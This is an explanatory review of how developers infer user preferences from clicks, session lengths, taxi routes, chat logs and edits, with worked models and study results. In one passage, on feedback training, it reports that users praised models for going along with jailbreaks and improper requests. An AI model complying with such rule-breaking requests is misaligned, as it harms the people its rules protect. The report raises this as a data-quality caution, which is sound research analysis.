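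User controls such as "see less like this" buttons are another source. On most platforms, at most a few percent of people ever use them. Defaults also have a large effect. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither number directly measures how many people want to see like counts. Still, the rare clicks are informative. When Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, the "worth your time" score rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts fell by 8% to 10%. Some at the workshop hoped that a chat assistant could collect people's wishes in their own words, but others doubted that users who ignore a button would write full sentences to an assistant.

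Even large changes to a feed's ranking usually shift general measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over several months. Feeds could still affect well-being, because an experiment that changes only some users' feeds can't detect effects that reach everyone, such as a change in what people post. But a platform can't simply train on answers to "Are you satisfied with your life?", because those answers hardly depend on which posts it showed.

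### Recent tests of different feeds

Some researchers now test alternatives without a platform's help. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others that moved hostile political posts lower in people's Twitter feeds and found no drop in likes or shares. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test of three feeds, covering about 20 million posts. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third favoured constructive discussion and made toxic posts and very frequent posters less prominent. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and in weekly surveys people reported enjoying the platform as much as before. Broad measures such as enjoyment rarely move, so this is better evidence that the change did little harm than that users wanted it.

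*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, a newer study, found that X's feed on average amplified posts that conflicted with many users' own values, particularly Democrats' values. The researchers think that Democrats often reply to such posts to argue, and that the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more of these posts, but they haven't yet tested this causally. If they are right, a plumber who replies to a bad tap-repair video to warn people to turn the water off first may be shown many more like it.

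## Could enough behavioural data reveal what a person wants?

If clicks are a poor guide to what users value, a platform can also log how long people pause, what they scroll past and what they buy afterwards, for more people and over more years. Whether the extra data would help depends on how people's wants lead to their behaviour, and on how much of that connection a developer can learn from behaviour alone.

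Economists have traditionally relied on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. Paul Samuelson set out an early version in 1938. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) explains that economists often define preferring one option to another as choosing it. On this view, a server log is extremely valuable because every line records a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept revealed preference as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but point out that people who fail at something achievable didn't necessarily want to fail. For example, someone who spends a Saturday trying to fix a dripping tap may make the drip worse without wanting to.

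### The smart pantry and the tired radiologist

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the inversion problem with an imaginary smart pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer wants happy customers and isn't trying to exploit the owner. The pantry never runs out of milk, and it finds new foods that the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to manage this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that the owner finishes every bag, so it orders larger bags, then more of them. Although the pantry's predictions are correct throughout, the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

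Their other example is a system that reads X-rays. Developers rarely have a physical ground truth to train on, so they use radiologists' diagnoses. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. A model that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will therefore copy the errors they make when tired, but the hospital wants their considered opinion. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such system that accounts for fatigue, and say that developers typically don't even collect data on how many hours the radiologist had worked.

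They conclude that more data alone is not a solution, because it improves predictions of behaviour without making the mental state behind it any clearer. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a developer is trying to decide whether the pantry's owner likes eating this many Doritos or just can't resist them. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | likes them) ÷ P(data | can't resist them).

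If both kinds of owner finish 95% of the bags they open, the two probabilities are equal and the odds don't change, even after a thousand bags. A thousand bags do give the developer a very accurate estimate of the 95%, which is enough for the pantry to predict how much its owner will eat.

But the claim is too strong if "data" includes every possible record of behaviour. The owner's old receipts show that they only ever bought small bags, and someone who was happy eating Doritos by the kilo would have little reason to do that. A record of working hours would show radiologists' diagnoses changing over a shift. These are new kinds of data rather than more of the same, and interpreting them still takes some psychology. The developer has to assume that people choose better in the shop than in front of an open bag, and that radiologists judge better when they are fresh.

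Some mistakes also appear in every record of a given kind. Kleinberg and colleagues note that baseball umpires call strikes in an irregular oval, although the rulebook specifies a rectangle. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval, and a million more calls would only make the oval more precise. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite research on knee pain, in which clinicians were more likely to miss physical problems in Black and low-income patients. Comparing morning diagnoses with evening ones wouldn't reveal that bias if it lasted all day.

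### Two sessions of 14 items

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned the pantry problem into a mathematical model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. They treat the user as two decision-makers. An impulsive side reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a considered side looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. The platform in the model wants to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Four numbers describe a session:

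- **v** is the average value of an item to the considered side while it still wants more.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time that one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the considered side still wants another.
- **p** is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the person moves on to the next item without thinking. The researchers call this "moreishness".

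A session has a wanted part followed by an unwanted part. The person consumes one item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Once the considered side has had enough, the person can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive side. The probability of at least one unwanted item is p, the probability of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Putting the two parts together gives

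expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

A wanted item gives the person v but costs them W, because they could have been doing something else. An unwanted item gives them nothing and still costs W. So

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If this is negative, the considered side decides not to visit, and both length and utility are zero. The table compares two users for whom W = 1 and v = 1.5:

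| q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 × 0.5 = 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1 |

A platform that measures average session length would rate these two sessions as equally good, although one is worth seven times as much to the user.

Suppose the platform makes the second user's feed more moreish. At p = 5/6, the expected number of unwanted items reaches 5, the session lasts 15 items, and the utility is 5 − 5 = 0. Above 5/6, the utility is negative and the user quits. In the platform's data, sessions get steadily longer until this person suddenly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the value of p that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility.

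Moreishness isn't always bad, since people often enjoy the things they find hard to put down. Suppose an item's average value is 1.5 + p instead of a fixed 1.5, with q still at 0.9. Utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 9.7 at p = 0.68, and falls back to zero at p = 0.93. Expected session length keeps rising, from 10 items to 12 and then to 24. Longer sessions therefore go with higher utility at first and lower utility later, and a platform that sees only session length can't tell where the change happens.

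Engagement can mislead even when the user never acts on impulse. If someone needs three videos on average to learn how to fix a tap, and each is worth 3, their utility is 3 × (3 − 1) = 6. If the same advice takes ten videos worth 1.2 each, their utility is 10 × (1.2 − 1) = 2, but the session is more than three times as long. In the model, a platform can still safely maximise engagement if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

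### What the session lengths leave out

The two users in the table have the same average session length, but a platform with enough data could compare the full distributions. The first user leaves after a single item in 1/14 of sessions, or about 7%. The second does so only if the considered side wants to stop and the item fails to draw in the impulsive side, which happens in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of sessions. More data would therefore distinguish these two users, as long as the platform also assumed the model was correct.

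Session lengths don't reveal a user's utility in general, because the length formula gives the same result when p and q are swapped. A session consists of two random waits, one governed by q and the other by p, and their total has the same distribution whichever comes first. Take v = 3 and W = 1. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the user gets 10 wanted and 4 unwanted items, for a utility of 10 × 2 − 4 = 16. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, the user gets 5 wanted and 9 unwanted items, for a utility of 5 × 2 − 9 = 1. Recording more sessions can't distinguish these cases, because every statistic of their lengths is the same. The length formula also doesn't include v, so the platform couldn't calculate the utility even if it knew p and q exactly.

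Whether people visit in the first place provides better evidence. In the model, the considered side makes that decision by comparing the whole session with the alternatives. The utility formula can be rearranged as

expected utility = v/(1 − q) − W × expected length,

so a person visits only if W is below the total value of a session divided by its length. Suppose v = 1.5, q = 0.9 and people's values of W are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. At p = 0.8, the limit is 15/14, or about 1.07, so everyone visits. If the platform raises p to 0.9, the average session grows from 14 items to 19 and the limit falls to 15/19, or about 0.79. Now only 58% of people visit, and the total for every 100 people drops from 1,400 items to about 1,100. A platform that looked only at its visitors' sessions would count this as an improvement, but one that also counted the missing visitors would suspect that it had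 made the feed worse.

This is still revealed preference, applied to a decision that people are more likely to think about. It works less well when people open the app without thinking, and the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues found that social media use is partly a habit. Kleinberg and colleagues mention another exception, a video embedded in another site, which can draw a person in before the considered side has decided anything.

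The researchers suggest several other tests. A break in the feed gives a user's considered side a chance to leave, so if many people leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Even a small survey would distinguish the two users whose p and q are swapped, because among long enough sessions, satisfaction rises with length when q is larger than p and falls when p is larger. But they say that conclusions from design changes depend on the designer's intuition about what a break or autoplay does to people, as well as on the data.

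### Inferring rewards from taxi routes

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it. Reinforcement learning normally works in the other direction, using a given reward to find behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given way of behaving optimal.

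That set always includes a useless answer, a reward of zero everywhere. It makes all behaviour equally good, so, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, it is a possible solution whatever the person did. If a driver takes the motorway to work, a developer can "explain" this by supposing that the driver has no preferences at all, even about getting to work. Early methods dealt with this by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

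The margin approach has trouble with ordinary people, who make mistakes. There may be no sensible reward function under which everything they did was clearly the best choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that people usually choose well but sometimes don't:

P(route) = e^reward(route) ÷ Z.

Z is the sum of e^reward over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if three routes have rewards of −10, −11 and −12, a driver takes them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predicted routes have the same average features as the routes people drove. The "maximum entropy" in the title refers to choosing, from all the distributions that meet this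 condition, the one that adds no further preferences between routes.

This also rules out the all-zero reward. If every route had a reward of zero, drivers would be equally likely to take any of them, including absurd detours, and real drivers don't behave like that.

The researchers collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips, dropped roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy, and trained the model on a fifth of the rest. They then used it to predict the most likely route between the start and end of each of 7,403 other trips. On average, its routes matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers covered, compared with 75.3% for a margin method and 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for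 the fastest-route model.

Taxi records contain information about what drivers want besides speed. But Ziebart and colleagues' model was given the destination, which is most of what people would call a taxi driver's goal, and only had to learn how drivers get there. (They also proposed using the model to infer destinations from the first part of a trip.) The weights it learned don't show why drivers prefer certain routes, either. The researchers assumed that drivers balance time, safety, stress, fuel and wear on the car, and a weight against left turns could reflect any of these.

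The formula also treats mistakes as random. If all 25 drivers overlook the same shortcut, the model will infer that they dislike it, and data from more trips will make this conclusion look more certain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and others showing that systematic errors make this kind of inference inaccurate.

### A person who wants the opposite

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes neither the person's choices nor their ranking of outcomes. Other ambiguity disappears when the observer sees the person in more environments. A driver who takes the motorway may like speed or may dislike turns, and the observer can tell which by watching them in a city where the fastest road has the most turns. Armstrong and Mindermann take both points from earlier work by Amin and Singh on people who always act optimally.

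Their own argument drops that condition. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including all their biases and blunders:

planner(reward) = behaviour.

Suppose one person values a washer video at 3 and a plumber's advert at 1, and always picks the option they value most, so they pick the video. A second person values the video at −3 and the advert at −1, but always picks the option they value least, so they pick the video too. If the second person's values are the negatives of the first's for every other option as well, the two will always make the same choices, in every environment, although they want exactly opposite things.

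The same construction works for an ordinary, partly rational person. Any planner has an opposite that acts on a reward as the original would act on the negative of that reward. Pairing the opposite planner with the negative of the original reward therefore produces the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is no more data to collect. Even then, any reward function fits the person's behaviour, given a suitable planner. They also use a result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an assistant does, its losses would be at least half the worst possible losses under at least one of the reward functions that fit.

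When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The opposite explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as short as the true one, and simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

Preferring simpler explanations favours some worse ones. A programmer could take a complete description of the person's behaviour and add one line saying that the person wants nothing and just acts this way, or that everything the person does, including eating Doritos, is exactly what they want. Either program is hardly longer than the description, and every explanation has to be able to generate the same behaviour. A realistic explanation also needs details about human error, which makes it longer. In one experiment, people changed how much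 they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to include why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Only one part of this argument, the result about opposites, has been proved. The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a realistic explanation must be much longer than the silly ones, and they support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are.

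One objection is that nobody is perfectly anti-rational, since a person who wanted to live and always chose the worst way of doing so would soon die. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that a developer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planners that can't come from observation alone. Ruling out the perfectly anti-rational person is one such assumption, and a very safe one. But it doesn't help with the smart pantry, where both explanations describe an ordinary person. The practical difficulty is choosing between assumptions that are all plausible.

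### Which assumptions would be enough?

Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $5 today to $10 tomorrow, but prefers $10 next Sunday to $5 the Saturday before. Someone who discounted money at a steady daily rate would choose the same way both times. A standard model in behavioural economics explains the difference by assuming that people multiply the value of everything that isn't immediate by a number β. If one extra day otherwise makes no difference, the first choice means that 5 is greater than 10β, so β is less than 0.5. In the second choice, β applies to both amounts and cancels out, so the person takes the $10. With enough choices like these, a developer could estimate how impatient someone is and correct for it.

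Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems by Evans and others that infer people's preferences and specific biases at the same time. They also mention a more flexible approach, which starts with the assumption that a person makes only random mistakes and then adapts to fit the systematic ones.

If a developer has the right model of people's mistakes, those mistakes can help show what people want. *Human irrationality* (2021) has the subtitle "both bad and good for reward inference". In the taxi example, a perfect driver would always take the route with a reward of −10, so the log would not show how the other two routes compare. Under the formula, an imperfect driver takes the −11 route 24% of the time and the −12 route 9% of the time. From those percentages, the developer can infer that the driver prefers the −11 route to the −12 route, and by how much.

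But a developer with the wrong model can be confident in a wrong answer. β also doesn't show which of the person's two attitudes to money is the real one. In the session model, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan choose to treat the considered preferences as the real ones. Most people would probably agree with that choice about Doritos, but someone who is always planning for next Sunday may also be making a mistake.

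People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, even though the argument about planners applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn just by watching behaviour. If so, a developer could try to find out what these are and build them in. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant that used one group's assumptions about what counts as a mistake would sometimes "correct" choices that another group stands by.

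A developer may be able to improve a product without settling all this. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that correcting search clicks for position was a big improvement, even without a full theory of the searcher's mind. They suggest comparing several kinds of behaviour. Clicking on an article is fairly automatic, while reading to the end or writing a comment takes more thought. Where these measures differ, the system should be less sure that people want what they click on. A smart pantry built this way would order all the fruit its owner eats but treat it as uncertain whether the owner wants the Doritos. Trusting the slower measures alone wouldn't reveal a person's fully considered preference, because even writing a comment is partly automatic. Estimating what people would choose if they thought even harder requires a mathematical model of how behaviour changes with thought, and Kleinberg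 and colleagues say that psychologists have mostly not built such models.

### What people's surroundings reveal

A person's surroundings are also evidence of what they want, since people arrange them to suit themselves. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Anyone who walks into a room and sees one knows not to knock it over, even if nobody has said so. Someone must have built it, and they would hardly have made the effort if they didn't care about it.

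*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. In one example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and there is a vase on the shortest path. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door will break the vase. The algorithm instead takes into account what people must have been doing before the robot arrived. Suppose a vase in that spot would have a 10% chance of surviving a year if the people in the house didn't care about it, and a 95% chance if they did. Finding it intact then multiplies the odds that they care by 9.5. If the probability that they care was 50% before, it rises to about 90%, and the robot can go around the vase. The researchers used the algorithm to infer both what a robot should avoid damaging and how people like their environment organised.

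The original algorithm had to simulate every past that could have led to the present, which is feasible only in very small, grid-like worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced this with neural networks that learn to simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, the system reproduced a skill after seeing just one state that the skill had produced.

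This evidence is useful because it records effort over a long period. Keeping a vase intact for a year takes repeated care, so an intact vase is less likely than a click to reflect a single impulse. But a room is still the result of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to it. A perfectly anti-rational person who hated vases would also have kept this one safe.

The more realistic problem is that a person's surroundings also reflect mistakes, poverty and other people's decisions. A tap may have dripped for a month because the tenant doesn't mind, can't afford a plumber or is waiting for the landlord. Lindner and colleagues' test doesn't show how well their method would work in such cases, because the single state came from an agent already performing the skill optimally.

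## What do chat logs and edits show about what users want?

People often tell a chatbot what they are trying to do, which hardly anyone does on a video site. They also complain when a reply is wrong, and sometimes say why. A chat log is still byproduct data, but it records people's goals partly in their own words.

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, expects chat logs to keep gaining value now that developers have scraped most of the web, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025). OpenAI had already trained InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Newer methods also use what people write after reading the model's reply.

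### Whose conversations developers train on

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic was the last to do so, switching in September 2025 from asking for consent first to training on chats unless the user opts out. The evidence on Amazon is thinner. Its written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside the chatbot, which said that the company may review conversations to improve its AI models.

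OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic let users opt out. The researchers write that Google and Meta gave no clear way to do so, but the study's comparison table lists one for Google. Several policies changed during the study, so these findings from 2025 may not match users' settings in late 2026.

Default settings affect whose behaviour ends up in the data. Developers typically exclude business customers' chats unless the business opts in, so a plumbing firm's quotes and schedules are probably missing while its customers' questions are included. Most consumers never change a default. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues see as an attempt to make people feel guilty about turning it off.

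People who opt out of training may differ from those who don't. Suppose 10% of users opt out, and 20% of their chats are about health, compared with 5% of everyone else's. Health then makes up 6.5% of all chats but only 5% of the training data, and the developer can't correct this without looking at the chats it promised to leave out. A single person's record can have gaps too. OpenAI and Google both offer temporary chats that they don't train on, and people presumably use these for the questions they most want to keep private.

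Researchers outside AI companies mostly work with two public collections of chat logs. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a site where visitors compare chatbots, so many of its users were testing a model and may not have needed the answer. Neither group is a random sample of chatbot users.

### What one conversation leaves unclear

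Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how to stop a tap dripping, and it explains how to change a washer. The tenant asks again about a mixer tap, and the assistant explains how to replace the cartridge. The tenant says the leak is from the handle, so the assistant suggests a new seal and adds that this is an easy job. The tenant types "thanks", clicks the thumbs-up and asks for a message to the landlord. The tenant deletes two of the draft's three paragraphs, copies the third and never returns to the chat.

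| Signal | What a developer might conclude | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request | The first reply was bad | The tenant forgot to say what kind of tap it was |
| Correction | The second reply was wrong | A worn cartridge was causing the leak at the handle |
| Thanks | The new seal worked | The tenant was being polite and hadn't tried it yet |
| Thumbs-up | The advice was accurate | The tenant liked hearing that the job was easy |
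| Deleted paragraphs | The tenant prefers short messages | The landlord already knew what they said |
| Kept paragraph | The tenant approved the wording | The tenant didn't read it closely |
| Leaving the chat | The problem was solved | The tenant gave up and waited for the landlord |

The log still contains more information than a list of clicks would. It includes the type of tap, where the tenant thinks the leak is, and the fact that there is a landlord. The main uncertainty is whether each reply helped, which a developer needs to know before rewarding it.

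### Finding feedback in a million conversations

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that people give without anyone asking for it. They started with the first 300 conversations of more than one turn in the LMSYS collection, and removed those that weren't in English or were offensive. In the remaining 223, they found 101 cases of feedback, spread over 77 conversations:

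- 37 people repeated or rephrased a request.
- 24 asked for something that the reply should have included.
- 18 said that the reply was wrong and explained how.
- 13 said only that it was wrong.
- 9 expressed approval, for example by thanking the model.

Complaints outnumber praise by about ten to one. The researchers point out that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical benefit. A developer who treated silence as disapproval would therefore misjudge most satisfied users.

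To find feedback at scale, the team gave a language model the definitions of these types and asked it to mark matching passages. On the hand-checked conversations, 58 of the 134 passages it marked were correct, a precision of 43% (the share of marked passages that really were feedback) and a recall of 58% (the share of real feedback that it found). It got the type right in only 38 cases. The researchers consider many of the errors debatable. For instance, one user said they wanted to know how the model worked, then asked whether they could build it on their own computer. The language model labeled this a complaint about missing information, while the human annotator considered it a new question.

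The method produced about 174,000 examples from the whole collection. The team then trained three pretrained models on replies that had received positive feedback. A human judge preferred the trained models' replies to the original models' replies 69% to 81.5% of the time. But the original models had learned only to continue text, so almost any set of decent chat replies would have made them better assistants. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the replies with positive feedback were especially good.

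Estimates of how common feedback is also differ. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the messages in a much larger WildChat sample. About 45% of follow-up messages were either praise or another attempt at the same request, and the rest were new requests. The hand-labelled sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two teams used different criteria to separate complaints from new requests. In the tap conversation, the question about a mixer tap could count as either.

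Sincere positive feedback can also be bad training data. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts in both collections. When they read the conversations, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In the LMSYS data, many of the praised replies came from "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to get a model to break its rules. The praise correctly shows that these users got what they wanted, but a developer wouldn't want a model to repeat the behaviour.

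### Does training on complaints help?

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint can improve a model. They took replies that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones. In one version, it saw only the original request. In the other, it also saw the first reply and the complaint. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests. These are the scores after training on WildChat (the two tests use different scales):

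| Model and test | New replies without the complaint | New replies using the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints helped on short questions and hurt on long ones. With LMSYS conversations, the benefit on short questions almost disappeared, but the harm on long ones remained.

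The researchers suggest that users already spell out what they want in WildBench requests, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow such requests less closely. This is plausible because the model is trained to give the improved reply straight after the original request, before anyone has complained. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to change a washer, and 100 of them then ask for a list of tools. The model is trained on those 100 complaints and learns to include the list from the start, though the other 900 people may not have needed it.

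The tests could also be at fault. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new reply directly. The reply that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that results like these come from judges that fail to detect when a problem has gone away.

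To test this, they needed replies with known mistakes. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model damage each answer in four ways, for example by swapping cause and effect. One of their illustrations is a database command for deleting inactive users. Without its final condition, it still looks normal but deletes every user. The same model and a smaller one then each tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix them. The team repeated the comparison on 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs. A third model checked whether the specific problem had gone:

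| Data and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted mistakes, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Even just stating that something was wrong raised the success rate on planted mistakes by about 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

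The researchers then selected the cases in which only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which reply was better overall. This judge chose the fixed reply 80.9% of the time on the smaller model's planted mistakes, which were easier for it to spot, but 54.6% of the time on the larger model's and 34% on real complaints. It seems to miss the same mistakes that a similar model can't find by itself, and to reward changes of style instead.

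The part with planted mistakes is convincing, because the mistakes were known and human annotators mostly agreed with the automatic check. Their agreement score was 0.81, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the real complaints it was only 0.24, so the 34% depends on labels that people often disputed. The check on the real data is also somewhat circular, because it tests whether a reply did what the complaint asked for, which favours a model that had read the complaint. And the experiment revises single replies without training anything. It gives good reason to distrust the 19% result, but it doesn't rule out real harm on WildBench.

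One of the team's preparatory steps is more informative about users' goals than the main experiment. They used a model to classify real complaints, and it classified 47.9% as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, for example, has revealed a personal requirement. Training on that complaint as a correction would teach the model to give everyone vegan recipes.

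### Learning from the whole history

Jin and colleagues deal with such differences by keeping track of the user. Their system reads a person's past conversations and writes a short description of what that person seems to like, which they call a persona. When someone complains about a reply, the system rewrites the reply to address the complaint. This gives a pair consisting of the new reply y⁺ and the old reply y⁻. Training then increases

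log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] ).

Here p is the model's current probability of giving a reply after reading the conversation and the persona, and p₀ is that probability before training. As in the reward model for InstructGPT, σ turns a difference into a number between 0 and 1. β controls how strongly each pair counts. At the start, p equals p₀ for both replies, so the bracket is zero and σ gives 0.5. If the model doubles the probability of the new reply and halves that of the old one, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8. This method, direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model for the training step.

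The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way and had another model, o3, compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones in 100 users' later conversations. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before this training and 52.0% after it. A version trained on replies rewritten from scratch, without the users' complaints, won 46.3%, so the complaints accounted for only about 6 points of the 19.5-point gain. Giving the trained model the persona when it answered raised its win rate to 54.9%.

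Filtering mattered more than either. Training on users' complaints improved the overall score by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. The filter uses reward models to remove low-quality examples, including rewrites that score lower than the original reply. Much of the data was evidently poor, since people make harmful requests and contradict themselves. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in 2026 that automatic judges often miss corrections that only a user could supply, so a filter like this may also discard some of the most useful feedback.

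Ten people also compared replies and preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. But they judged randomly chosen turns from other people's conversations, so they had to guess what the user had wanted, as the contractors for InstructGPT did. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the team also had Llama generate new assistant replies around the users' original messages, so some users in the training data appear to complain about replies they never saw.

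Personas can mislead because what people ask for depends on the task. From the histories of 5,000 WildChat users, the system classified 84.5% as preferring serious, formal replies and 4.9% as preferring casual ones. That may partly reflect what people use ChatGPT for. Someone who only asks for help with job applications will look very formal, but might still want a joke in a birthday message. Jin and colleagues noticed similar cases, such as users who want every step in maths but a quick summary for everyday advice.

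### Edits and accepted suggestions

Someone who edits a draft reveals more than someone who rates it, because the final version shows what they were willing to send. Editing also takes effort, which people rarely spend on text they already like. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tried to turn edits into descriptions of what the user wants. Their system, CIPHER, works as follows:

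1. When a new document comes in, find the most similar past documents and the preferences that the system inferred for them.
2. Combine those preferences into one description, such as "brief, with bullet points", and write a draft that follows it.
3. Let the user edit the draft, and count the words or word fragments that the user inserts, deletes or replaces.
4. If the user changed more than a little, ask a language model what preference would explain the edits, and save its answer for next time.

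The system never retrains the language model. It stores the preferences it infers as ordinary sentences, which users could read and correct.

The "user" in the main experiment was GPT-4 with secret instructions to prefer, for example, bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful stories for news articles. The system wasn't told where each document came from. Across 200 documents, CIPHER's best version reduced total editing from about 48,300 units to 33,000 for summaries, and from 31,100 to 8,400 for emails. A system given the secret instructions needed about 6,600 units for summaries and 1,900 for emails. CIPHER therefore achieved about 78% of the possible reduction for emails but only 37% for summaries.

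Learning a single preference for all documents worked badly. For summaries, two methods that took this approach led to more editing than a system that learned nothing, because a style that suits one kind of document can be wrong for others.

A system can need fewer edits without having a more accurate description of what the user wants. The researchers also checked how often each inferred description was closer to the true instructions than to those for another kind of document. The version of CIPHER whose emails needed the least editing passed this check 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version passed 49% of the time but needed about 50% more editing. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact ranking isn't reliable, but a developer who saw only the amount of editing could easily pick the version with the less accurate description.

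A simulated user is also more consistent than a person. GPT-4 edited every draft that it judged to break its instructions. A tired employee may send a passable draft unedited, and the system would then record that the draft's style suited them. Gao and colleagues had three people edit 20 summaries from CIPHER and from the system with the secret instructions, but told them which preferences to apply. This shows that people can carry out such edits, but provides little evidence about whether their own edits would reveal stable preferences.

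Programming tools collect a simpler version of this signal on a very large scale. When an editor suggests the next few lines of code, the programmer either accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. Suppose a developer gives the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is a, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

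0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25.

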